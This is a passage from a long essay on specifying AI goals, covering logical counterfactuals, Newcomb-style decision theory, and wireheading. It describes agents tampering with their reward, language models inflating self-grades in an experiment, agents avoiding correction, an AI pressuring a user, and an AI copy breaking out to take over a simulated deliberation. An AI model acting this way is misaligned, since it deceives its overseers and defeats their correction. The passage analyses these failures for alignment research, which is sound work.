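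Demski gave readers a more familiar example from chess. A player sees that a queen sacrifice leads to checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players sacrifice their queens, that poor players bungle long combinations, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski first presented this reasoning as an example of the mistake. When questioned, he conceded that a player can reasonably expect more bad moves after one that looks bad for other reasons. He still objected to cases where the move looks bad only because the player predicts later blunders.

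Random exploration doesn't help, because crossing at random also counts as crossing for a bad reason, so the troll can punish it. An agent that learns and also reasons logically might cross safely many times, then find the proof and stop. Agents that learn only from rewards can also fail against such a troll, but *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* treats their case as less severe. It attributes their failure to a low initial estimate of the value of crossing combined with punished exploration, whereas an agent that starts out optimistic crosses.

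*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives an earlier mathematical form of the problem. It challenges Garrabrant's conjecture that the lengths of proofs could separate the genuine consequences of an action from the spurious ones. Designers who want to use proofs need something like the chicken rule to block spurious proofs, but that rule works against them in Troll Bridge.

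### Overwriting the action

The remaining reading doesn't assume that the AI's program outputs something it doesn't. It interferes with the world instead. In the mathematics of causation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, a model is a set of equations, each of which gives one variable in terms of its direct causes. For the lamp, three are enough:

$$B=\text{AI}(I),\qquad R=B,\qquad L=R\cdot F$$

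$I$ is the AI's input and $B$ is the bit it writes. $R$ is 1 if the relay closes, $F$ is 1 if the fuse is sound, and $L$ is 1 if the lamp is on. An intervention that sets $B$ to 0 replaces the equation $B=\text{AI}(I)$ with $B=0$ and leaves the other equations and the values of $I$ and $F$ unchanged. In the universe with the sound fuse, $L$ then changes from $1\cdot 1=1$ to $0\cdot 1=0$.

This operation is often called surgery, because it cuts a variable off from its causes. Evidence about $B$ is no longer evidence about the fuse, so the power surge that misled the AI earlier drops out of the calculation.

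The philosopher David Lewis had a similar account of ordinary "what if" sentences. To judge what would have happened if someone had acted differently, he considered a world that matches ours until shortly before the act. Then a small miracle breaks our laws of nature locally, for example by making a few extra neurons fire. Afterwards the laws hold again. Surgery sets the value directly and leaves out how it came about, whereas Lewis's miracle can happen a little earlier, so that the act follows from it naturally.

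When the action is a single bit, the two accounts are nearly the same, since both need only a little charge in a different place. They differ much more when the action is a million-bit program. Two unrelated programs of that length differ in about 500,000 places, and overwriting them all is hardly a small miracle. One flipped bit in an earlier comparison might be enough to make the AI output the other program, but that flip could also affect other parts of the AI's computation, and there may be no single flip that leads to a given program.

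A world hypothesis covers the whole of reality, and Pearl saw a difficulty with applying his own method to such a model. An intervention comes from outside the model, so when nothing is outside it, in his words, "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

Myrvold, in *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, argues that the difficulty is less serious than it sounds, because whether a quantity counts as external depends on how an investigator treats it. A textbook may first hold the Sun fixed while a planet moves around it, and later include the Sun's motion. A physicist can find the effect of an electric current by solving the field equations once without the current and once with it switched on at some moment, then taking the difference between the solutions. Myrvold holds that any good physical theory should allow both treatments, one that includes everything and one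 that leaves something outside.

The two treatments also have to agree. If the laws are deterministic and also fix the past from the present, two exact histories that differ at noon must have differed at every earlier time. Myrvold solves this by describing the histories less exactly. Before a coin toss, two histories can differ by amounts too small to measure and still lead to heads in one and tails in the other. Described more coarsely, they are the same until the toss and diverge afterwards.

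This works much better for a coin than for a computer. Engineers design digital circuits so that tiny disturbances die out, so two histories in which the AI writes different bits must usually differ in something large, such as its input, or in something rare, such as a hardware fault. A designer can still treat the AI as external and compare the two solutions, but must first decide what counts as part of the AI.

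### Justifying where to cut

Counterfactual insertion is a form of surgery: it puts a new blob into the world without accounting for how it could have got there. In the five-and-ten problem, the designer replaces the agent's output in the universe's code with a constant. The universe then returns 10 if the constant is 10 and 5 if it is 5.

Spurious proofs can't affect this calculation, because it never supposes that the AI's program returns a different result. This holds even if the AI has proved which action it will take. When a commenter asked Slepnev what his search for proofs adds to this simple substitution, he admitted that it adds little apart from detecting when the world also calls a second program that provably returns the same value as the agent.

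The designer instead has to justify where to make the cut. Each row below describes a different way to make the lamp AI write a 0 when its program returns a 1.

| Place of the cut | What the altered world contains | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Output register | A 0 in the register, while the AI's memory still shows that it chose a 1 | Anything that compares the two finds a fault |
| Last comparison in the calculation | A processor that got one comparison wrong | The error may affect other results as well as the output |
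| The AI's code | A different program from launch onwards | In QACI, the code may no longer match the copy in the observations |
| The AI's input | An AI with different information, or with a different goal | The change to the input may have effects of its own |

The output register is the most natural place to make the change, since changing it alters the least else. But suppose the designers have confined the AI, as QACI requires, and installed a monitor that compares the register with the AI's memory. If the two disagree, the monitor cuts the power to the whole room, including the lamp.

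If the AI's program returns a 1, leaving the 1 in place scores 0.8. Overwriting it with a 0 triggers the monitor and scores 0, so the AI stays with the 1. If the program returns a 0, leaving it in place scores 0.04, because somebody may use the wall switch. Overwriting it with a 1 triggers the monitor, the room goes dark, and the score is 0, so the AI stays with the 0. Whichever bit the program returns scores higher than the alternative, just as the agent's choice of the five made the ten look worthless. But if the AI had actually decided to write the 1, the monitor would not have reacted, because the AI's memory would also have shown a 1.

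The designer could avoid this by cutting earlier, before the AI records its choice, so that the memory and the register agree. But the earlier cut brings in the side effects from the lower rows of the table, and the designer then has to decide which of them count as consequences of the action.

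## If copies or predictions of the AI exist, where should the action be changed?

The AI's register and its memory normally agree because both hold the output of the same program. Things outside the machine can depend on that program too. A backup computer may run it, the designers may have tested it the day before, and a rival may have read the code and predicted its output. Overwriting one register would leave the backup's output, the test result and the rival's prediction unchanged, but all three would have been different if the program itself had returned a different bit.

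### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers have argued about a similar case since 1969, when Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a version with an open box that contains $1,000 and a closed box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already made her prediction and left. She put the $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise she put nothing in it.

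Let $q$ be the chance that the closed box is full. If only the agent's act changes, $q$ stays the same. If the prediction changes with the act, $q$ is 99% when the agent takes one box and 1% when it takes both.

| Act | Closed box full | Closed box empty | Average if only the act changes | Average if the prediction changes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 | 1,000,000$q$ | $990,000 |
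| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | 1,000,000$q$ + 1,000 | $11,000 |

Changing only the act favours taking both boxes by $1,000, whatever $q$ is, but changing the prediction as well favours taking only the closed box by $979,000. If the predictor's accuracy is $p$, the closed box alone is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,p$ and both boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)+1{,}000$. Taking only the closed box is therefore better whenever $p$ is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

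### Two robots with the same code

Demski and Garrabrant describe two robots that run the same source code and have had the same experiences, and ask whether one of them should act as if its decisions controlled both. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar case with payoffs, in which two identical reasoners in separate rooms can each cooperate or defect. The table shows the first reasoner's payoffs.

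| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Defect** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If we change only the first robot's act, defecting gains it $1,000 in either column. If we change what the shared program returns, both robots always act the same way, so the choice is between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each.

This conflict arises only because each robot wants money for itself. A goal about the world needn't favour one robot over the other. If it counts both robots' money, cooperating raises the total from $1,001,000 to $2,000,000 when the twin cooperates, and from $2,000 to $1,001,000 when the twin defects. Cooperating is then better even if only one robot's act changes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz recommends this kind of solution, which keeps the ordinary decision theory but builds an agent that cares what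 happens to others. He accepts that his agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

### Changing what the program returns

Wei Dai proposed a more general solution in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post that introduced what is now called updateless decision theory. He considers an AI's decision algorithm, $S$, which has received an input and must return an output. If $S$ returned $Y$ instead of $Z$, every program that calls $S$ with that input would receive $Y$ and run differently from then on. The same is true of any program that calls a different subroutine whose output always equals that of $S$. Wei Dai treats the physical universe as one of these programs, with the AI inside it.

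The designer gives the AI a list of such world programs and a utility function $U$ over their execution histories, which are complete records of how they run. Let $E$ be a list of histories, one for each program, and let $P_Y(E)$ be the probability of those histories if $S$ returns $Y$. The AI returns the $Y$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{E} P_Y(E)\,U(E)$$

In a small world program based on the lamp, two computers run the AI on the same input, and a safety device cuts the power if their outputs differ.

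```
World(fuse, switch):
  first  = Agent(input)
  second = Agent(input)
  if the fuse is blown, return 0
  if first and second differ, return 0
  if first = 1, return 1
  if somebody has used the wall switch, return 1
  otherwise, return 0
```

The program returns 1 if the lamp is on at noon. As before, the fuse is sound with probability 0.8, and somebody uses the wall switch with probability 0.05. If the agent returns 1, both calls return 1 and the utility is 0.8. If it returns 0, both calls return 0 and the utility is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. The updateless agent therefore returns 1.

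Changing only the first call causes the same problem as the monitor did. The outputs then differ and the utility drops to 0, so whichever bit the program has settled on seems right, even though both computers have the same goal.

An agent that changes one call can still end up with the better output. If it is still unsure what the other computer will write and assigns probability $c$ to a 1, then writing a 1 is worth $0.8c$ and writing a 0 is worth $0.04(1-c)$, so it writes the 1 if $c$ is above about 5%. But its success depends on its initial expectations, whereas the updateless agent finds the better output directly.

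The two computers might also receive different inputs. Suppose the first receives "left" and the second "right", and the lamp lights only if they write different bits. Considered separately, neither input gives a reason to prefer either bit. A later version of the theory therefore chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the expected utility of a mapping $f$ as

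$$EU(f)=\sum_{E} M(f,E)\,U(E)$$

where $M(f,E)$ is the probability of history $E$ if the agent uses $f$. With two inputs and two possible bits there are four mappings. Two of them light the lamp, and as both computers run the same program, they settle on the same one.

The theory is called updateless because the agent doesn't discard the worlds that its input rules out. In an example called counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, she pays the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts it would have paid on heads. Wei Dai's world program starts the agent with $100. If the predictor is always right, an agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 either way. An agent that sees heads and then considers only that outcome refuses to pay.

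Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory brings a similar idea into causal surgery, which cuts a variable off from its causes and sets it by hand. For the two computers, let $O$ be the output of the AI's program on its input $I$:

$$O=\text{AI}(I),\qquad B_1=O,\qquad B_2=O$$

Causal decision theory intervenes on $B_1$, the bit that one computer writes. Functional decision theory intervenes on $O$, so $B_2$ changes as well. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction also depends on $O$, with a 1% chance of error.

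This differs from treating the action as evidence, although both approaches favour taking one box. Suppose a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent that treats its choice as evidence may refuse to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. But the lesion doesn't run or model the agent's decision procedure, so surgery on $O$ doesn't change whether the agent has the lesion. A functional agent that enjoys smoking therefore smokes.

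### The case for changing one place

Causal decision theorists reply that the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, argues the point with a blackmail case. A person can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and will never be in a similar position again. Under functional decision theory, the person should not pay, because blackmailers rarely target people who predictably refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, since the person is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

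The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. The right box costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Functional decision theory recommends the left box, even though the agent can see the bomb.

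In a reply to MacAskill, Demski compares the complaint to a gambler's after losing an excellent bet. Agents who take the left box almost always find no bomb there and save $100. Wei Dai adds that the answer depends on what the agent cares about. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether it is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about their own body has good reason to go right in case they are real. An updateless agent can't have this preference, because its utility function covers whole histories and, like the lamp goal, has no marker for "me". Wei Dai considers this a real problem for humans but sees no reason to give an AI such selfish values.

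Changing the action in only one place also leads to strange results. Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) discusses a story in which Death has perfectly predicted where a traveller will be tomorrow. The traveller can stay in Damascus or spend $1,000 fleeing to Aleppo. If the traveller's location changes while Death's stays fixed, whichever city the traveller expects to choose looks more dangerous than the other, which is a reason to switch. Yudkowsky and Soares then offer the traveller, for $1, a truly random coin that Death can't predict, which would give a real 50% chance of survival. A causal agent that has settled on even odds of staying or fleeing refuses the coin, because it already calculates as if its chance of survival were about a half.

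### What counts as the same program?

To change every place that depends on the program, a designer needs a way to recognize them. MacAskill argues that there may be no fact about which places those are. He imagines two calculators that are identical except that the second prints a minus sign wherever the first prints none, and omits it wherever the first prints one. They compute different functions if the sign means the same on both, but the same function in different notation if the second comes from a country where people read the sign the opposite way. MacAskill thinks neither description fits the physics of the calculators better than the other.

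The ambiguity can also make too many things depend on the AI. Most accounts of computation involve mapping physical states onto the steps of a program, and a complicated system allows many such mappings. MacAskill suggests that part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under one of these mappings. Changing the algorithm's output would then change the economy, and therefore the value of the world being scored.

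Demski agrees that functional decision theory needs a better account of computation, but thinks other questions need one too, such as whether an organism is suffering. He also suggests that which things depend on a program might be a subjective matter, as probabilities are for many Bayesians. That may suit an agent making its own decisions, but a designer writing a goal still has to pick one answer, because the AI's scores will depend on it.

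Imperfect predictors raise a further problem. On the blog of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Demski and Garrabrant consider treating exact copies as fully under an agent's "logical control", with control falling off sharply for copies that are only similar. They don't know how this would work. The accuracy of a predictor isn't enough to settle it. Consider two predictors who are each right 99% of the time:

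- One runs the AI's program and misreads the result in 1% of cases. If the program's output changes, so does the prediction, and taking one box is better by $979,000.
- The other knows only who made the AI. She has noticed that 99% of one company's machines take one box and 99% of another's take both. Changing this AI's output leaves her prediction alone, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

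Their past predictions could be identical. MacAskill has a similar example in which Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, so a predictor only needs to know where someone is from. He thinks most realistic predictors would work in a similar way, so functional decision theory would usually recommend taking both boxes, contrary to the intuition that motivated it.

Demski replies that the dependence might be partial. Perhaps 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and the story influences their choice. If a Scot who read it were to choose differently, those others might choose differently too. Demski doubts that so weak a link would change the prediction, and isn't sure that an agent should take one box against such a crude predictor. But the link doesn't have to be strong. If taking one box raises the chance that the closed box is full by $d$, it gains

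$$1{,}000{,}000\,d-1{,}000$$

so it is the better choice once $d$ exceeds 0.001. A tenth of a percentage point of dependence is enough to reverse the decision, and nobody has a general method for measuring dependence at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. Their procedure must be given a graph of everything that depends on the program's output. Pearl showed how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment, but no comparable method exists for non-causal dependences. They call this "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of their theory.

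Schwarz doubts that the supposition behind the graph makes sense. If the program returns 1, then "$O = 0$" is mathematically false, and he knows of no good model for supposing falsehoods of this kind. He also asks what should happen to the program's outputs on other inputs. If they change too, the theory might recommend an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different problem.

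Demski thinks causal decision theory faces the same difficulty, though less visibly. If the laws of physics are mathematical, a deterministic world in which the register holds a different bit is also mathematically impossible. He would consider the difficulty damning if some other approach could avoid it, but he doesn't believe any can. In July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* described the wider debate as an impasse, with each side holding to its intuitions.

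### Choosing a place means choosing a decision theory

For a goal specification, the two theories correspond to different ways of rebuilding the world. In the eight-cell world, 10110100, suppose that cells 2 and 3 hold the AI's output and cells 5 and 6 hold a copy's output. Both outputs are 01. The plain pair of programs keeps the other six cells as they are, so writing 11 in cells 2 and 3 gives 11110100, and the copy's output is still 01. A different pair could record that cells 5 and 6 match cells 2 and 3, instead of storing the contents of cells 5 and 6. Writing 11 in cells 2 and 3 then gives 11111100, and the copy's output changes too.

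Both pairs pass the round-trip test. The plain pair gives causal decision theory's answer, and the pair that preserves the match gives functional decision theory's. Preserving a relation between cells looked like a fault when it made writing a bit blow a fuse, but functional decision theory requires it for a copy. QACI's weights don't distinguish the two cases when the output is computed, and they give slightly more weight to the plain pair because it is simpler. A designer who used this method to locate the AI's action would therefore lean towards causal decision theory without having chosen it.

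Finding both copies and averaging over them would not help either, because the method changes only one location at a time. In the lamp program with two computers, each such change makes the outputs differ and scores 0, so the average is also 0.

Leake hopes to leave the choice of decision theory to the people who answer QACI's question. If they score actions by their consequences, they would first have to decide which runs of the program change with the action. They would have to consider tests the designers may have run before launch on slightly different data, and runs inside simulations that somebody built to deceive the AI. If anyone predicted the AI without running it, they would also have to estimate how much that prediction depends on the program.

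They would also have to decide whether to judge an action by what they already know or by what they would have thought beforehand. Suppose a blackmailer will cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the AI pays $1,000, and makes the threat only when she predicts that the AI will pay. Once the threat has arrived, paying costs less than refusing. But an AI that pays always receives the threat and loses $1,000, whereas one that refuses receives it only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that it will pay. If she makes that mistake in a fraction $r$ of cases, refusing costs $1{,}000{,}000\,r$ on average, which is less than $1,000 when $r$ is below 0.1%.

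The choice would also affect the successor that Leake expects the AI to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal agent able to rewrite itself would abandon causal decision theory for future dilemmas but keep it for those already under way. A scoring function that changes only the AI's action would have a similar effect. If somebody makes a prediction by studying the successor, that prediction comes after the action, so a successor that takes one box against that predictor scores higher. If somebody made a prediction by studying the first AI before its launch, that prediction stays fixed, so a successor that takes both boxes against that predictor scores higher. The answerers would have to decide whether they want an AI that treats the two predictors differently because of when they made their predictions.

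## Can the action change the goal that is supposed to judge it?

The lamp AI's goal was a formula that nothing inside the world could alter. A working AI usually gets its goal from part of the world that its actions can change, such as a program on a nearby computer, a camera, or a person's replies. Such an AI can raise its score by lighting the lamp or by changing whatever reports that the lamp is lit. Researchers often call the latter wireheading, after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres kept stimulating themselves instead of eating.

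### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau model this possibility with an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent takes an ordinary action and gives the box a program. The box runs the program on whatever the world sends, and the agent observes only the result. The initial program passes everything through unchanged.

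Four variants of AIXI, the idealized learning agent, can use the box, and each has a different aim. The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1 every time. It will do this even if it is unsure that the box exists, as long as it thinks the probability is above $1/(2-\bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the average reward it expects without the box. It may also start at a lower probability. For an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds.

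A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations match a certain pattern, and the value of success halves with each step it takes. Suppose reaching the real goal takes 20 steps, but three observations are enough to match the pattern. The agent then uses the box if it assigns a probability above $2^{3-20}$, or about 1 in 131,000, to the box's existence. A prediction-seeking agent, whose goal is to predict its next input correctly, uses the box to produce a sequence so regular that its predictions can't be wrong.

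The fourth agent seeks knowledge by looking for observations that rule out as many hypotheses about the world as possible. It has no lasting use for the box, because the box would show it only observations it had chosen. Ring and Orseau conclude that this kind of agent may be the best basis for a general AI, though they offer arguments rather than full proofs. Such an agent would not help a designer who wants the lamp on, because it cares about the lamp only as something to learn from.

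A deluded agent may still be dangerous. In a later version of the model, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, and the reinforcement-learning agent can collect the maximum reward only as long as its code stays intact. Ring and Orseau show that, in a simple case, its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. It can also keep watching the real world, since it needs to falsify only the reward.

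### Language models that grade themselves

Some methods of training language models have the model judge its own work. If that judgement sets the reward, it can act as a delusion box, because the model can raise its reward by writing a higher grade instead of doing better work. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) derives a condition under which a model gains by manipulating its reward, then tests it.

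In their model, the agent's reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends on an observation rather than directly on the state of the world. One action, which is always available, makes the expected reward 1. Honest work on the task earns at most $r$ on average, where $r$ is below 1. Each step counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before it. An agent that always manipulates collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, while one that works honestly for a single step and then does whatever is best collects at most

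$$r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Manipulation is worth at least $1-r$ more than the alternative, and $1-r$ is always positive. For example, if $r$ is 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, manipulation is worth 10 and the alternative at most 9.8. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the experiment mainly tests whether real models find the manipulation during training.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In the *Control* condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In *Honest*, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In *Selfgrade*, the model's own grade was the reward. The figures below are approximate and come from the summarization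 task. Inflation is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy.

| Condition | Model grades itself | What sets the reward | Result on summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No | External measure | Llama's reward and accuracy both 0.20 |
| Honest | Yes | External measure | Inflation of 0.55 |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade | Llama's reward 0.95, accuracy 0.05; inflation of 0.92 |

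*Honest* and *Selfgrade* use the same prompt, so the coupling between grade and reward accounts for the difference of 0.37. The other 0.55 was present without that coupling. Some of it may come from the external measure, ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and so gives a low score to a good summary in different words. On film reviews, inflation under *Selfgrade* was only about 0.20, and under *Honest* it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral inflated its grades under *Selfgrade* but still got 75% of its arithmetic right, so a model can learn a task while exaggerating its success.

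These models are small and had a very easy way to cheat. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when they don't affect its reward, for instance to influence whether people deploy it. The result also doesn't show that either model planned anything, because training simply reinforced high grades.

Researchers disagree about what such training produces. One critic of Demski's work on wireheading argued that reward shapes what an agent wants without becoming the thing it wants. On this view, an AI that came to care about diamonds before it learned how its training worked might keep caring about them. Demski replied that no feedback can count against a model of the process that actually gives out the rewards, because that model will always predict them at least as well as a model of what the designers meant. The self-grading experiment fits Demski's point,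 but it doesn't test an AI with settled goals of its own.

### Judging the future by today's function

Suppose a scoring program on the AI's computer checks a lamp at noon and returns 1 if it is on. The AI can write a 1 to the lamp's relay, or it can rewrite the scoring program to always return 1. If it rewrites the program, the lamp will be on only if the fuse is sound and somebody uses the wall switch. The main remedy is to change what the AI maximizes.

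| Action | Chance that the lamp is on at noon | Score the AI will receive | Today's function applied to that future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a 1 to the relay | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rewrite the scoring program | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

An AI that maximizes its future score rewrites the program, and an AI that applies today's function to the future lights the lamp. If $V_w$ is the function that the computer will hold at noon in world $w$, the two AIs maximize, respectively,

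$$\sum_w P(w\mid a)\,V_w(w)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_w P(w\mid a)\,V_{\text{today}}(w)$$

The AI that lights the lamp may know that it could get a score of 1 by rewriting the program. It doesn't do so because its current function gives a future with a dark lamp a 0, whatever the rewritten program returns.

Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed agents of this type as an alternative to reinforcement learning, under the name observation-utility agents. Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes them as assessing plans with the current utility function instead of predicting what that part of the system will output later. Demski compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. A reward maximizer tries to maximize the output of "the function in the scoring program", whatever that turns out to be, while an observation-utility agent assesses plans with the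 function itself.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) represents these designs as causal diagrams, in which an arrow means that one thing can influence another. An agent can have a reason to influence something for the sake of its reward only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to the reward. In the reward maximizer's diagram, one such path runs through the future scoring program. If today's program does the scoring, that path disappears, because today's program existed before the action. A diagram can rule out a motive but can't establish one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

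If the goal is judged from camera images, the AI could also tape a picture of a lit lamp over the lens. A function of only the latest image would score that future 1, even if the function itself never changed. A function of the whole history of actions and observations could penalize the taping. In the extreme case, it could reward only one exact course of behaviour, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a designer who knew the right behaviour in such detail could program it in directly.

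Hibbard (2012) instead applies the utility function to the agent's model of the world. If an AI tapes a picture over its camera, its model includes that action and the lamp in the model is still dark, so the trick scores 0.04. The designer then has to specify how to recognize a lamp inside a model that the AI learned, which is much like finding a blob inside a hypothetical universe. Hibbard accepts that such a rule makes assumptions about the environment, so it will not work in every possible one.

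The approach also needs the model to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is fair for gross errors, but learning can cause trouble even when the beliefs are correct. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model stores 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If the AI switches models but its utility function still reads the numbers the old way, the AI's preferences are reversed.

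### When today's function is wrong

Holding a scoring function fixed also preserves its mistakes. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent on a grid can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the scoring function initially rewards rocks. The agent gets a corrected function if it walks past the user, but it can also change the function's settings itself. A standard reward maximizer changes the settings so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, then collects them all.

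An agent that judges the future by its current function does better only if it also ignores how a correction would change its later behaviour. Otherwise, it predicts that a corrected version would stop collecting rocks, so it avoids the user and keeps the wrong goal. An agent that plans as though its current function will control all its later actions has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. A one-shot AI takes no later actions, but it can build its wrong goal into a successor.

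The designer might prefer an AI that knows it is uncertain about its goal and tries to learn. Dewey also described an agent like this. As *value learners and wireheading* explains, it considers each possible future and weighs the utility functions by the probabilities it would give them if that future came about:

$$\sum_w P(w\mid a)\sum_V P(V\mid w)\,V(w)$$

The action now appears able to influence the goal again, because it can affect $w$, and $w$ affects which function the AI believes in. Suppose the AI thinks the user is equally likely to want the lamp on or off at noon. It can ask, and then do as the user says. It has a 0.8 probability of succeeding if it tries to turn the lamp on and 0.96 if it tries to leave it off, so asking is worth 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.88.

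Alternatively, the AI can pressure the user into saying "off". An AI that takes every reply at face value becomes certain that the user wants the lamp off. It expects a score of 0.96, so it applies the pressure. An AI that knows a forced reply carries no information remains undecided and expects 0.5 whichever bit it writes, so it does much better by asking honestly. Both AIs evaluate the future by a fixed rule and differ only in how they interpret evidence about the goal.

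*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) traces the danger to the values an agent already has while it is learning new ones, which can make it want to manipulate the learning process. Armstrong claims a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions. But somebody still has to specify how evidence should change the agent's beliefs about the goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that the AI can't learn this rule from its data, because the true goal never appears there. A designer could derive the rule by assuming that users act more or less rationally, but an AI using it would misinterpret replies it had tampered with. Even an AI with a good rule may want more information badly enough to interrogate the user by force.

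Everitt and colleagues also discuss using the function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. On the grid, the policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent then gains nothing by pressuring the user, because the user in the hypothetical case never experienced that pressure. But the agent has to learn enough about how the user makes corrections to predict what the user would have chosen. It may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the harmless policy.

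### A goal with its source in the past

QACI also relies on a hypothetical reply, but its question and answer come before the AI's launch. The AI's action has no causal effect on the week in which the person writes, or on the scoring expression, which takes no input. A designer who instead rewarded the AI according to a score on a screen would reintroduce the delusion box, however carefully someone had defined the goal behind the score.

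This protection covers the true score, but not everything the AI does to estimate it. The person who would have answered may still be alive, and is probably the best source of evidence about what they would have written. An AI that can reach them while it is computing has a reason to question them, and only its confinement prevents this. If one of the observations fetched pages from the internet on demand, part of the goal's definition would come from after the launch, when the AI could influence it. The argument also assumes that the search doesn't select an answer forged after the launch.

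An action can also change the goal in ways that don't require backward causation. Demski describes an AI that maximizes whatever an ideal society would decide after long deliberation. The AI can't compute that decision, so it has to reason about what it would be. Suppose the society's members realize that they are a thought experiment, and simulate the real world to understand what they are deciding about. Their simulation contains an exact copy of the AI. If the copy can break out and take over the deliberations, the real AI can reason that the copy will make the same choice it does. It then has a reason to choose a takeover, because the copy could make the society's decision as easy as possible to satisfy.

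QACI's answerers could easily end up in the same position. They probably have the AI's code, and since their replies can include calculations of any length, they might well run it to see what it returns. Suppose the AI can return either a good plan or text so persuasive that anyone who reads it gives it the top score. The copy they run returns whatever the AI returns, so if the AI returns the persuasive text, the answerers read it before they write their scoring function.

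| What the answerers read | Score for the plan | Score for the persuasive text |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The persuasive text | 0.5 | 1 |

An AI that considers changing only its own action compares scores within a row. It returns the plan if it expects its copy to return the plan, and the text if it expects the text. An AI that follows functional decision theory treats the copy's output as changing with its own, so it compares 0.9 with 1 and returns the text. Its choice determines which scoring function the answerers write, even though they write it before the AI acts. Everitt and colleagues' diagrams would show this path only if somebody added the AI's program as a separate node, with arrows to both the AI and its copy.

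Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence it has over its estimate of its own goal and act as if it affected only the real world. This resembles causal decision theory. The AI in the table would then treat the scoring function as fixed, but it would still return the text if it started out expecting its copy to do so. A designer who also wants the AI to cooperate with its copies in the real world would need a rule that changes the program's output in the real world but not where that output helps define the goal. Demski sees a possible link between causal decision theory and AIs that accept correction, but expects this picture to be wrong in some respect.

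The AI can influence the answerers even if they never run it, because they might foresee what it will do. For example, the AI considered earlier could raise its score from 0.80 to 0.95 by breaking out of its computer. Answerers who foresee the break-out might try to prevent it by giving the top score to some harmless action that is trivial to find. An AI with a reputation for breaking out would then score 1 without doing so, while a well-behaved AI would face the harder task and score 0.80. If the AI's decision procedure treats such predictions as something it controls, the AI has a reason to be dangerous.

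The answerers could avoid both problems by ignoring the AI's likely output and refusing to adjust their scores to its threats. But they would have to keep doing this for thousands of imaginary weeks, while scoring programs whose effects they need to understand. Demski prefers not to let the AI's good behaviour depend on assumptions about what people will do.

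## Can a learner that predicts its own actions supply the link?

So far, designers have had to specify the link between action and world. An agent that learns from experience might discover the link instead, since it can observe its own past actions. Most work on this idea starts from AIXI, Hutter's idealized learning agent, which treats its actions as coming from outside the world.

### How AIXI chooses

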